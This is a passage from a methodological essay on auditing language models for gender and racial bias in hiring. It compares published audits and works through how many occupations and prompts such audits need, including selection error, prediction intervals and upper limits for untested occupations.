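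The estimate of the shift is less precise than one would expect from so many profiles. The paper's main regression gives the height of GPT-4's curve a standard error of 0.006 on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary regression, which the researchers ran as a check, gives 0.226, nearly forty times as much. The larger figure is about what one would expect if the evidence consists of 41 occupations instead of 410,000 separate profiles. With that standard error, GPT-4's shift at the median could be anywhere from roughly zero to 22 points. Generating another million profiles for the same 41 occupations would not narrow that range much.

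### Changing the occupations in a test

Changing the list of occupations and scoring the same models again also shows how much the choice of occupations matters. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) does this with BiasNLI, a benchmark that uses 164 occupation words. A model reads a pair of sentences, such as one about a doctor who buys a bagel and one about a man who buys a bagel, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer is neither, and the score is the percentage of pairs the model gets right.

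The researchers picked 10% of the occupation words at random, about 16, and rebuilt the test with only those. They repeated this 100 times, then did the same with 25% and 50% of the words. On the full list, three of the five models scored 42%, 45% and 51%. On the small lists, their scores overlapped so much that the models' order often depended on which words were picked. Scores varied less with longer lists, as expected, partly because two random halves of the same list share many words.

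Rewording the sentences had a large effect even when the occupations stayed the same. When the researchers made the verbs negative, so that neither the doctor nor the man bought a bagel, one model's score fell from 41.6% to 13.4%. They also added a short clause after the occupation in Winogender sentences, such as "who just returned from the beach". This raised one model's rate of gender-dependent answers from 15.4% to 23.5% and slightly lowered another's. All of these models are now outdated, but the random-subset test is easy to run and would work on any current audit with enough occupations.

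An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) make a similar comparison for hiring in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*. They had models write an email telling an applicant the outcome of a job application, without specifying whether to accept or reject. The prompts used 300 first names associated with White, Black or Hispanic men or women. Three models from 2023 wrote emails for a short list of seven roles and a long list of 41. Each list included one prompt with no job title. The short list was mostly jobs with a strong gender stereotype, such as secretary and carpenter.

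The two lists gave nearly the same average gender gaps. Across the nine combinations of model and ethnic group, the gap changed by at most 0.9 points between lists, and only one gap changed sign, from +0.3 to −0.6. For White applicants, Mistral-7B favoured men by 2.3 points on both lists.

That stability could still hide large differences between jobs if they cancel out. The paper also groups the jobs by the education they require. For White applicants, Mistral-7B's gap in favour of men ranged from 0.8 points for jobs that need a doctorate to 2.9 points for jobs with no formal requirement. Random variation between emails accounts for roughly half of the variance between the six education groups, which leaves a spread of about half a point. Individual jobs probably differ more, since the largest group combines 16 of them.

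The description of the applicant mattered far more than the list of jobs. These are Mistral-7B's acceptance rates for White applicants over the long list:

| Applicant described as | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 76.5% | 77.3% | −0.8 |
| Highly qualified | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0.0 |
| Somewhat qualified | 52.8% | 42.9% | +9.9 |
| Not qualified | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0 |

Almost the whole 2.3-point average comes from the applicants described as "somewhat qualified". When nearly everyone is accepted or nearly everyone is rejected, there is little room for a gap. An audit that uses only excellent applications could find almost no spread between occupations even if the model's bias among borderline applicants varies widely from job to job.

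The paper also gives secretaries as an example of a human-like stereotype, because GPT-3.5 accepted fewer men than women for that role in all three ethnic groups. The gap averaged 3.6 points in favour of women across the groups, but the same model favoured women by 2.3 points across the whole short list. With only a few hundred secretary emails per group, noise could easily explain the difference. To show that a model treats an occupation unusually, an auditor has to compare the gap for that occupation with the average gap, not just with zero.

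### Why hiring audits disagree

Published hiring audits have tested very different jobs and reached different conclusions. An and colleagues write that two early audits, by Veldanda and colleagues (2023) and Armstrong and colleagues (2024), were limited to ten job categories or fewer. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) summarises three others: Gaebler and colleagues (2024), the JobFair benchmark (2024) and a study by David Rozado (2025). It also reports a new test that used résumés in the standard Japanese format.

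Three more audits cover a range of professions. *FAIRE* (2025) compared résumé scores. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models about hiring, qualifications and pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had models estimate salaries, suggest jobs and write recommendations.

| Audit | Jobs tested | Main result |
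|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and colleagues | 3 occupations | Some hiring bias |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 10 occupations | Bias that followed stereotypes |
| Gaebler and colleagues | School teaching | Women modestly favoured |
| JobFair | Healthcare, finance, construction | 7 of 10 models biased against men in at least one sector |
| An and colleagues | 40 occupations and one unspecified | Small gaps, with Hispanic men often lowest |
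| Rozado | 70 professions | Women favoured by nearly all of 22 models |
| *FAIRE* | Several professions | Direction varied by profession for GPT-4o |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | 24 fields | Women hired more often but usually offered less pay |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | 4 roles in 2 sectors | Women favoured in all four roles |
| Roy and colleagues | 14 roles | Little or no effect of names linked to race or caste |
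| Keita and colleagues | 24 job categories | Higher salary estimates for men |

The audits from 2023 and 2024, *FAIRE*, and the study by Gerszberg and colleagues all tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they describe past models rather than current ones. The results of Keita and colleagues may not apply to the latest models either, because the models they tested include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

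The choice of jobs can explain some of the disagreement. In JobFair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were significantly biased against men in all three sectors. Some other models were biased in only one or two, so an audit of a single sector could have missed their bias. Gaebler and colleagues tested only teaching, a mostly female profession in the United States. If models follow the human pattern, a teaching audit would tend to find an advantage for women. But a narrow choice of jobs can't explain why Rozado found an advantage for women across 70 professions.

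Measured bias can change direction between professions even when the true bias is the same. The shifts that *FAIRE* highlights for GPT-4o are between 0.02 and 0.16 of a point, small enough that noise could reverse their sign. An auditor would need to subtract the noise before concluding that the professions differ.

Audits of the same jobs can reach opposite results depending on what they measure. Gerszberg and colleagues asked the same models about both hiring and pay, using the same 120 résumés. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women, but most offered women less pay. All five models that Keita and colleagues tested also gave lower salary estimates for women, by about 1% to 3%. By contrast, the median pay gap between men and women in the same job was zero in the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected. Those profiles described people who already held the job,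 rather than applicants the model was asked to value.

The gap an audit measures also depends on how it indicates gender. In the main test by Keita and colleagues, the versions of a résumé differed in name, title and pronouns, and in wording such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers also varied these separately. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. An audit that changed only the name would probably have found a smaller gap for the same jobs.

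Bias can vary more between models than between occupations. Hoffstedde and colleagues had five models score 60 résumés from 1 to 10, each under twelve men's and twelve women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The effect size, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, ranged from 0.17 for nurses to 0.26 for secretaries, with doctors and finance managers in between. Across models, it ranged from 0.07 (not statistically significant) for Llama 3.3 to 0.38 for GPT-4o. Audits could therefore disagree more because they tested different models than because they tested different roles. But four roles are too few to rule out much larger gaps between other occupations.

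An early audit and a recent one could disagree even if they tested the same jobs, because models change. Gao and colleagues found a gap in favour of men only in the 2023 model they tested.

Combining fields can hide the largest gaps. Gerszberg and colleagues found the largest gap in consulting, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. When they pooled all the fields, the gap shrank to less than 3 cents. But the 11-cent gap is the largest among many combinations of field, model and prompt, so chance probably exaggerated it somewhat.

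Because these audits differ in several ways at once, comparing their headline results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of jobs. A direct check is to run one audit's list of jobs through the other's prompt, on the same model and with the same applications. If the two lists then give similar averages, the original disagreement came from something else. The spread within each list still needs comparing, because large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

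## Estimating the average bias across all occupations

Suppose a hiring audit finds that a model favours men by 2 percentage points on average, with a spread of 10 points between occupations. Before publishing, the auditor has to decide whether that average describes only the occupations tested or is an estimate for all 867 in the SOC. The figure is 2 points either way, but the margin of error can be several times larger in the second case.

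### The tested occupations as the whole subject or as a sample

Statisticians call the tested occupations fixed if the conclusion is about those occupations alone, and random if they stand for a larger population. A hospital that hires for seven occupations and tests all seven can treat them as fixed. Its only uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts, and more prompts will remove nearly all of it. But if an auditor tests 15 occupations to learn about 867, a different 15 could have given a different average, and the margin of error has to allow for that.

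In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni suggests deciding whether the items in a study are a sample by asking whether a repeat with different items would still be the same study. An audit of bias in hiring could replace carpenters with roofers and still be the same study, so its occupations are a sample. An audit for a carpentry firm would become a different study. It is valid to calculate a margin of error for the tested occupations alone or for all occupations, but it is a mistake to calculate it for one and publish a claim about the other.

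### Words, photographs and a single video

Psychologists ran into this problem with words. Suppose a researcher times volunteers to see whether they recognise nouns faster than verbs, using 20 of each. The usual analysis treated the volunteers as a random sample, but not the words. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark argued that this analysis supported conclusions only about the words used. The 20 nouns might happen to be easy to recognise, and a different set could reverse the result, however many volunteers took part.

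Clark proposed a test that allows for both kinds of chance. The researcher calculates one statistic, F1, that treats only the volunteers as a sample, and another, F2, that treats only the words as a sample. The combined statistic is min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2). If F1 is 6 and F2 is 5, both pass a typical threshold of about 4, but min F′ is 2.7 and fails. For a time, the *Journal of Memory and Language* expected researchers to report min F′.

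In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson checked these tests on simulated data. In extreme cases, using F1 or F2 alone gave at least ten times as many false alarms as intended. They also found that min F′ is too cautious when the words differ little, so it can miss real effects.

Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that words have to be a sample because nobody could list every possible word or sentence. Occupations, however, come in an official list, so an auditor can draw from it at random and could even test all of it.

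The same problem affects research on prejudice. Tests of implicit attitudes show people photographs of particular Black and White faces, and *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) points out that the analysis seldom accounts for the sampling of such items. Wells and Windschitl write in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that a study with too few items may not measure what it is supposed to. For example, an audit that compares only Daniel Hartley with Claire Hartley can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of those two first names.

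Yarkoni's main example is a replication with more than 2,000 participants at 31 sites. It tested whether describing a criminal's face makes people worse at recognising it later, and reported a robust effect in one of its two conditions. But every site used the same video of the criminal. Yarkoni reanalysed the data assuming that the effect varied between videos with a variance of 0.05, less than the 0.075 estimated between sites. The interval for the effect then included zero. An audit that sends 100,000 prompts about bank tellers has the same weakness if its conclusion is about hiring in general.

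### Objections to treating items as a sample

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, criticised how researchers had applied Clark's argument. Experimenters rarely draw words at random, and they often match the words in each condition for length and frequency, which removes much of the variation that the correction is meant to cover. Hiring audits match even more closely, because the man and the woman apply for the same job with the same application. This cancels out differences in how often the model accepts tellers and roofers, but the gap between men and women can still vary by occupation, and the between-occupation spread measures that variation.

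Another objection is that collecting more items doesn't explain anything. According to *Observing effects in various contexts won’t give us general psychological theories* (2021), a reply to Yarkoni, generalisation comes from theories about what different cases have in common. A good theory of why models favour men for some jobs would let an auditor test fewer occupations, but no such theory is precise enough yet. The best candidate, the share of women in an occupation, predicted the wrong majority gender for chefs in the study of 41 occupations.

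Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers should choose items for internal validity, which means making sure that the effect comes from what the researcher meant to vary, rather than for their resemblance to the items left out. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, by Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, proposes a documented procedure for selecting items from different categories and a plot that shows the result for each item instead of only the average. Auditors should publish such a plot, since an odd result for one occupation could be due to a badly worded title. But someone who claims an average for 867 occupations is also making a claim about the ones left out, so it matters a great deal whether the tested occupations resemble them.

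### The standard error of the mean gap

Suppose an auditor draws J occupations at random from a list of N and tests each with n pairs of applications. The average of the J measured gaps can differ from the true average across all N occupations for two reasons.

1. The draw may include too many occupations with large gaps in one direction. For a random draw, the variance from this source is spread² / J × (1 − J/N). The part in brackets shrinks to zero when J equals N, because then no occupation is missing.
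2. Each measured gap includes noise from limited prompting. If one pair has a variance of v, the average of n pairs has a variance of v/n, and the average over J occupations has a variance of v/(J × n).

The two errors are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of the mean gap = spread² / J × (1 − J/N) + v / (J × n)

The standard error is the square root of this total. The bank teller example gives a value for v. Each pair scores +100 if the model recommended only the man, −100 if it recommended only the woman, and 0 otherwise. With 26 informative pairs out of 200 and a gap of 6 points, the variance is about 1,264, so the standard deviation is about 36 points per pair.

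With a spread of 10 points and N = 867, these are the standard errors:

| Pairs per occupation | 15 occupations | 41 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 2,000 | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |

Increasing the number of pairs per occupation from 200 to 2,000 has almost no effect on the standard error, because the variance from the choice of occupations does not depend on the number of pairs. An auditor with a fixed budget should usually test more occupations with fewer prompts each. For instance, 3,000 pairs give a standard error of 2.6 points when divided among 15 occupations (200 pairs each), but 1.0 point among 150 (20 pairs each).

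Psychologists can't always do this. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* notes that participants may get frustrated or drop out if a test is too long, so experimenters have to choose a subset of items. This limit doesn't apply to tests of language models.

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors. With 41 occupations, it is about 3 points, so the average could be from −1 to +5. With 15, it is about 5 points, or 5.5 if the auditor accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few occupations. Neither audit shows that the model favours men on average. These ranges apply only to the average, and the gap in a single untested occupation could easily fall outside them.

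Setting the prompt noise to zero and solving for J gives the number of occupations a given margin requires. For a margin of 1 point, 1.96 × √(100/J − 100/867) = 1, which gives J = 266.

| Margin of error | Occupations needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 15 |
| 3 points | 41 |
| 2 points | 87 |
| 1 point | 266 |
| 0.5 points | 554 |

The number of occupations needed depends heavily on the spread. If the spread is 5 points instead of 10, 87 occupations are enough for a margin of 1 point. A small pilot on randomly drawn occupations is therefore worth running to estimate the spread before the auditor decides how many to test.

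If the occupations are selected at random, the standard error depends far more on how many are tested than on their share of the official list. An audit of 41 occupations covers 4.7% of the American list and 10% of the British one, but the standard error is about 1.5 points in both cases.

### Intervals that count only prompts or postings

An auditor who treats 15 randomly drawn occupations as fixed leaves out the first part of the formula. With 200 pairs per occupation, the remaining standard error is 0.65 points, and the interval around an average of 2 runs from 0.7 to 3.3. Because the interval excludes zero, the auditor would report a significant bias in favour of men. With 2,000 pairs per occupation, the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 2.4.

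These intervals are right for the 15 occupations but far too narrow for all 867. If the gaps followed a bell curve and many auditors repeated the audit, each with their own random draw of 15 occupations, the prompt-only interval would contain the true average for all occupations only 37% of the time with 200 pairs and 12% of the time with 2,000. If the true average were zero, 63% of the audits with 200 pairs and 88% of those with 2,000 would find a significant bias, about half of them in favour of men and the rest in favour of women.

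Gao and colleagues report an interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap. They resampled whole postings, which is appropriate because the four pairs for each posting are not independent, but this can't account for occupations missing from their pool.

The margin of error can be several times larger when the auditor resamples occupations instead of postings. A hypothetical audit draws 60 occupations at random and tests 100 postings for each, with four pairs per posting. If the spread across occupations is 10 points, resampling the 6,000 postings gives a margin of about 0.5 points, while resampling the 60 occupations, each with all its postings, gives about 2.5 points. Only the second margin measures how much the average would change with a different draw of occupations. Calculating it requires no extra prompts, but the auditor needs an occupation code for every posting.

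Gadhia and colleagues entered their 15 occupations in the regression as fixed terms. They estimated that training multiplied the odds of a woman by 3.14, with an interval from 2.14 to 4.62. The interval includes some variation between occupations because they grouped the errors by worker profile. But each occupation has two profiles, one with a university degree and one without, and they treated the two as independent in the calculation. In the worst case, both profiles would respond to training in exactly the same way, and the interval would widen to roughly 1.8 to 5.4. The increase would still be clear for occupations like these 15.

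### How many examples a bias claim needs

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how large a test has to be before anyone can claim bias with 95% confidence. The method uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often a sample average can fall far from the true average. It requires no bell curve, only a known variance and known limits on how large or small each value can be. For a test with equally many stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences, the number of examples must be greater than

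3.69 × (2 × variance + 1.33 × difference) / difference²

Here, the difference is the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of sentence, as a fraction, and the variance is how much one example's contribution to that gap varies. Ethayarajh assumed the largest possible variance, 4. Detecting that a system is 5 percentage points more accurate on stereotypical sentences then takes more than 11,903 examples, about 3.8 times the 3,160 in WinoBias. With WinoBias, the difference would have to be at least 9.75 points to be detected.

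The maximum variance is a very cautious assumption, because the system would have to get practically every sentence wrong to reach it. If it gets a quarter of them wrong, the variance is about 1, and the same formula requires only about 3,050 examples. In that case, WinoBias is just large enough to establish a 5-point difference.

The formula also assumes that every example is an independent draw from the population of interest, which makes the requirement too low for a claim about all occupations. Ethayarajh tested the method under roughly those conditions by sampling from a large set of sentence pairs for which the true difference between genres was known. Even with 100 examples, the intervals contained the true difference every time, which suggests that they are wider than necessary.

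The WinoBias sentences all come from 40 job titles that researchers chose deliberately. Sentences about the same title share whatever is unusual about it, so they are not independent evidence about other titles. If the gap had a standard deviation of 10 points across occupations and the 40 titles were a random sample, the margin of error would be at least about 3 points. Writing another 8,743 sentences about the same titles would satisfy the formula but would not lower that minimum.

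### When nobody drew the occupations at random

Purposive selection removes the basis for the standard error, because no random draw determined which occupations the auditor tested. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, provides an equation that works for any selection, random or not:

error = correlation × √((1 − f)/f) × spread

The error is the average gap in the tested occupations minus the average gap in all 867, and f is the fraction tested. The correlation is between each occupation's true gap and a variable that equals 1 if the auditor tested that occupation and 0 if not, calculated across all 867. A positive correlation means that the auditor tended to pick occupations where the model favours men.

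Meng's equation follows from the definition of a correlation. The covariance between the ones and zeros and the gaps equals f times the error. Dividing this covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) for the ones and zeros and the spread for the gaps, gives the correlation, and rearranging gives the equation. It holds however the auditor chose the occupations, but it assumes that the measured gaps are accurate.

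With 41 of 867 occupations tested, the square root is 4.49. At a correlation of 0.05 and a spread of 10 points, the error is 0.05 × 4.49 × 10, or about 2.2 points, which is as large as the average in the example. Meng also converts such errors into an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn units that would typically give an error of the same size.

| Correlation | Error with 41 occupations | Equivalent random sample |
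|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 points | about 320 occupations |
| 0.034 | 1.5 points | 41 occupations |
| 0.05 | 2.2 points | about 20 occupations |
| 0.10 | 4.5 points | about 5 occupations |
| 0.20 | 9.0 points | about 1 occupation |

The second row shows what a random draw typically produces by chance. A careful choice by judgement can do better, as the first row shows, but the auditor cannot tell whether it did.

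A correlation of 0.05 is more serious than it looks, because even extreme selection produces a correlation well below 1. If the gaps follow a bell curve, an auditor who picked the 41 occupations with the largest gaps in favour of men would reach only about 0.46. In the earlier example of a pilot that kept the ten largest measured gaps out of 100, the correlation was about 0.4, and those ten occupations gave a less accurate estimate of the average gap than a single occupation drawn at random would.

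Meng uses the 2016 US presidential election as an example. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is tiny, so anyone relying on it would be very confident in a wrong result.

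Compared with a random sample of the same size, a hand-picked list of occupations loses much less accuracy than a huge self-selected survey, because the population is smaller. Measured in standard errors of that random sample, the error is the correlation times √(N − 1), where N is the population size. For about 232 million voters and a correlation of 0.005, that is about 76 standard errors. For 867 occupations and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1.5. An average estimated from hand-picked occupations can still be quite wrong.

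A list can also be unrepresentative without distorting the average much. OccuGender, for example, consists of very female and very male jobs. Suppose the gap falls steadily from +8 points where 10% of workers are women to −8 where 90% are, and the average occupation is half female. The share of women in OccuGender's jobs averages 47.4%, so its average gap would be only about half a point too high, even though the list exaggerates how much the gap varies between occupations.

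The auditor can't calculate the correlation from the tested occupations alone, because they all have a 1. Meng suggests borrowing a plausible value from similar studies where the truth later became known. A short test of all 867 occupations, like the one in the design for a limited budget, could also give a rough value. Gadhia and colleagues could do the same on a smaller scale, since they ran the base model on all 84 candidate titles. Without such data, an auditor can still publish the error that a few different correlations would produce.

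### Weighting by employment

A simple average counts every occupation equally. If the gap is −8 points for registered nurses and +8 for animal scientists, the simple average is zero. Weighting by the number of jobs gives almost exactly −8, because there are far more nursing jobs. An auditor should decide before seeing the results whether to estimate the gap for the typical occupation or for the typical job.

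An audit can estimate the average bias per job by drawing occupations at random, each with a chance proportional to its number of jobs, and taking the unweighted average over the draws. An occupation drawn twice counts twice. Home health and personal care aides, who hold about 2.8% of jobs, would come up about once in every 36 draws.

Auditors may also hope that employment weights will correct a poor choice of occupations. They can help if the list includes some occupations from every kind of work but in the wrong proportions. They can't help with a kind of work that the list omits entirely. Here is an invented labour market with three groups, one of them untested:

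| Group | Share of jobs | True gap | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 50% | +1 | Yes |
| Sales | 30% | +4 | Yes |
| Care | 20% | −10 | No |

The true average per job is −0.3 points, but weighting the two tested groups by number of jobs gives +2.1. No choice of weights can give −0.3, because a weighted average of +1 and +4 always falls between those two values.

The standard correction for unequal selection is to weight each occupation by one divided by its chance of being selected. An occupation that the auditor would never have picked has a chance of zero, so its weight is undefined. With purposive selection, the other chances are unknown, and a bad guess about a very small one can give a single occupation an enormous weight.

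Meng shows that unequal weights make the error larger if they fail to reduce the correlation between selection and the gap. With 41 occupations and weights whose standard deviation is twice their average, an error of 2.2 points would grow to about 5.1.

The auditor can calculate how far the missing group could move the average. Office and sales jobs contribute 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.7 points. If the gap in care jobs is between −10 and +10, the average per job is between −0.3 and +3.7. The auditor could narrow that range by testing even a few care occupations, but not by reweighting the office and sales jobs.

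## Inferring the bias in an untested occupation

A company that buys a screening tool to hire roofers needs to know the gap for roofers. If the audit didn't test that occupation, the average gap over the tested occupations can be a very poor substitute, even when the auditor has estimated that average precisely.

### The range for one more occupation

In the earlier example, an auditor draws 41 occupations at random and finds an average gap of 2 points with a spread of 10. The confidence interval for the average runs from about −1 to +5. A prediction interval gives the range in which the gap of one further, untested occupation should fall, and it is much wider. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a formula for it. They were combining medical studies, but an occupation can take the place of a study:

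average ± t × √(spread² + standard error²)

The multiplier t is slightly larger than the usual 1.96 because the auditor estimates the spread from a limited number of occupations. With 41 occupations and 200 pairs of applications for each, t is 2.02 and the standard error of the average is about 1.6 points. The interval is 2 ± 2.02 × √(100 + 2.5), or about −18 to +22.

Testing more occupations narrows the first interval but hardly affects the second:

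| Occupations tested | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for one more occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −3.5 to +7.5 | −20 to +24 |
| 41 | −1 to +5 | −18 to +22 |
| 266 | +1 to +3 | −18 to +22 |

With 266 occupations, the auditor can be confident that the model favours men on average, but still can't tell whether it favours men or women for roofing jobs. If the gaps follow a bell curve with this average and spread, the model favours women in about 42% of occupations, and the gap is more than 10 points in either direction in about a third.

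In medical research too, an average effect can be clear while the effect in a new study remains uncertain. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed 14 studies of whether people with eating disorders find it harder to switch between tasks. They found a clear average deficit of 0.36 standard deviations relative to healthy people, with a confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.53. But the prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74, which just includes no deficit.

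### What the prediction interval assumes

The calculation assumes that the auditor drew the tested occupations at random and that nothing known about the untested one sets it apart. Higgins and colleagues argue that random sampling isn't strictly necessary, and that it is enough to judge that the effects are similar and that nobody could have said in advance which would be larger. An auditor who hand-picked the occupations could try to argue this, but it would be hard to do for roofers, because roofing is a mostly male job and several audits have found that models favour men more in such jobs. Higgins and colleagues accept that their condition fails when a known characteristic matters. The auditor then has to account for that characteristic first and apply the interval to the remaining variation.

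The formula also assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve. Other distributions with the same average of 2 and the same spread of 10 can give very different answers:

| Distribution of the true gaps | Occupations in which the model favours women |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 42% |
| −3 in 80% of occupations, +22 in the rest | 80% |
| +7 in 80% of occupations, −18 in the rest | 20% |

Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, implies that at least 95% of occupations lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the average, here between −43 and +47. Higgins and colleagues describe such intervals as impractically wide.

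A bell curve fits audits of generated descriptions especially badly, because most gaps in them are close to +100 or −100. With an average of zero and a spread near 100, the formula would give a prediction interval from about −200 to +200, although no gap can exceed 100 in either direction. Reporting the share of occupations at each extreme makes more sense.

Even when the assumptions hold, a 95% prediction interval is right 95% of the time only on average over many audits. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated thousands of sets of studies to measure how much of the distribution of true effects each interval covered. In one set of simulations, of five studies that differed widely, 60% of the intervals from the most reliable method covered more than 99% of the true effects. A few covered only 20%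 to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%.

They also found that when the true differences were small, the estimated spread was often zero and the resulting intervals were far too narrow. An auditor who tests a few occupations and estimates a spread of zero therefore shouldn't assume that the next occupation will have the same gap.

### When no tested occupation has a large gap

Buyers often care less about the average than about whether any occupation has a gap large enough to do harm. Suppose the auditor sets a threshold of 10 points in either direction, tests 15 randomly chosen occupations, and finds that none has a gap above it.

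Let p be the share of all occupations that exceed the threshold. A randomly chosen occupation is below it with probability 1 − p, so all 15 are below it with probability (1 − p)^15. If p were 30%, that probability would be only about 0.5%, and the clean result would be very surprising. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that gives the clean result a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^15 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 18%

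Up to 18% of occupations could therefore exceed the threshold. With 41 occupations, the limit is 7%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small trials in which no patient is harmed, and warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. For samples of more than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the shortcut of dividing 3 by the sample size, which yields 7.3% for 41 occupations.

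This limit doesn't depend on a bell curve, because it only counts occupations above and below the threshold. It does treat the list of occupations as endless. Official lists are finite, and each occupation the auditor tests leaves fewer that could have a large gap. Veterinary researchers use the exact calculation to decide how many animals to test in a shipment, as *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* does for a consignment of 100 salamanders. If D of the 867 occupations in the SOC exceed the threshold, the probability that 41 random draws miss them all is

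(867 − D)/867 × (866 − D)/866 × … × (827 − D)/827

This comes to 5.2% when D is 59 and 4.9% when D is 60, so the limit is 59 occupations.

| Occupations tested, none above the threshold | Most that could exceed it, at 95% confidence | Share of 867 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 155 | 17.9% |
| 41 | 59 | 6.8% |
| 100 | 24 | 2.8% |
| 245 | 8 | 0.9% |
| 824 | 0 | 0% |

The correction is small for the full SOC but large for a short list. If an employer hires for only 50 occupations and the auditor tests 41 of them at random, at most one of the 50 could exceed the threshold. This lowers the limit from 7% to 2% with the same amount of testing.

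### Missed gaps and hand-picked lists

These limits assume that the auditor detects every large gap in the tested occupations. With 200 pairs of applications, a measured gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a true gap of exactly 10 points has an even chance of being measured as less than 10. To account for missed gaps, the auditor divides the limit by the detection rate. If the audit detects only half of the large gaps, the limits double, to 36% for 15 occupations and 14% for 41.

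The auditor can detect more of the occupations with a true gap of 10 points by flagging every occupation with a measured gap above about 6 points. This catches 95% of them, but it also flags roughly a third of occupations with a true gap of 5 points. The flagged occupations then need a second test with more prompts.

Failing to find a gap is also weaker evidence than showing that the gap must be small. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any gap above a margin chosen in advance. When models ranked applicants, the margin was 0.067 positions. After adding 12,000 ranking slots, the researchers could conclude that any penalty was at most 0.052 positions. An auditor could require every occupation to pass such a test before reporting that it shows no meaningful bias.

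More prompts don't help if the task can't reveal the bias, for instance because the model accepts every applicant. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias in the numbers a model computes internally before it writes an answer. They compared these numbers for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences by beginners, and used the difference to measure how strongly the model represents a user as an expert. In three small models from 2024, details such as race and gender changed this measure even when they had little effect on the reading level of the model's answers.

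They then altered the internal numbers directly during a hiring task. One model's hiring rate rose from 49.6% to 74.6% when they pushed the numbers towards expertise, and fell to 24.8% when they pushed the other way. This is a reason to test more than one task before relying on a result that shows no bias, although an artificial change doesn't show that the model would discriminate in normal use.

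Purposive selection can make the limit much too low. If occupations with large gaps are half as likely to be on the list as the others, the limits rise to about 31% for 15 occupations and 13% for 41. If the list leaves out a kind of work, the audit sets no limit for that work.

Selection can also help the buyer. An auditor who looks for large gaps might be twice as likely to pick an occupation that has one, and finding none in 41 occupations would then lower the limit to about 4%. But this depends on the auditor correctly predicting where the large gaps are, and the scientists who tried to predict bias in hiring experiments were often wrong.

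### Predicting a gap from features of the job

An auditor who knows something about roofing can try to improve on the overall average. The usual method is to fit a regression to the tested occupations, relating the gap to features such as the share of women or the pay, and then to enter the values for roofers. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the predicted and true gaps. The remaining spread is the original spread times √(1 − correlation²):

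| Correlation | Remaining spread | 95% range around the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 points | ±20 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 points | ±17 |
| 0.7 | 7.1 points | ±14 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 points | ±9 |

A correlation of 0.5 would be respectable in most audits, but it narrows the range by only about 13%. These figures assume that the auditor knows the regression line exactly, so real ranges would be wider.

Gender composition is the natural feature to start with, although it gives the wrong majority for some occupations, such as chefs. A related feature is how often employers ask for a woman. Across detailed occupations, this had a correlation of 0.48 with Llama 3.1's choices for the Indian advertisements. The correlation fell to 0.41 when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave more weight to occupations with more advertisements.

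Pay is a less dependable predictor because its relationship with the gap differs between models. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model to choose women half the time, then compared the advertised wages of the jobs for which it chose women with those for which it chose men. The jobs for which it chose women paid about 57% less with Ministral and about 16% more with Llama 3. An auditor who applied one model's pattern to the other would predict the wrong direction.

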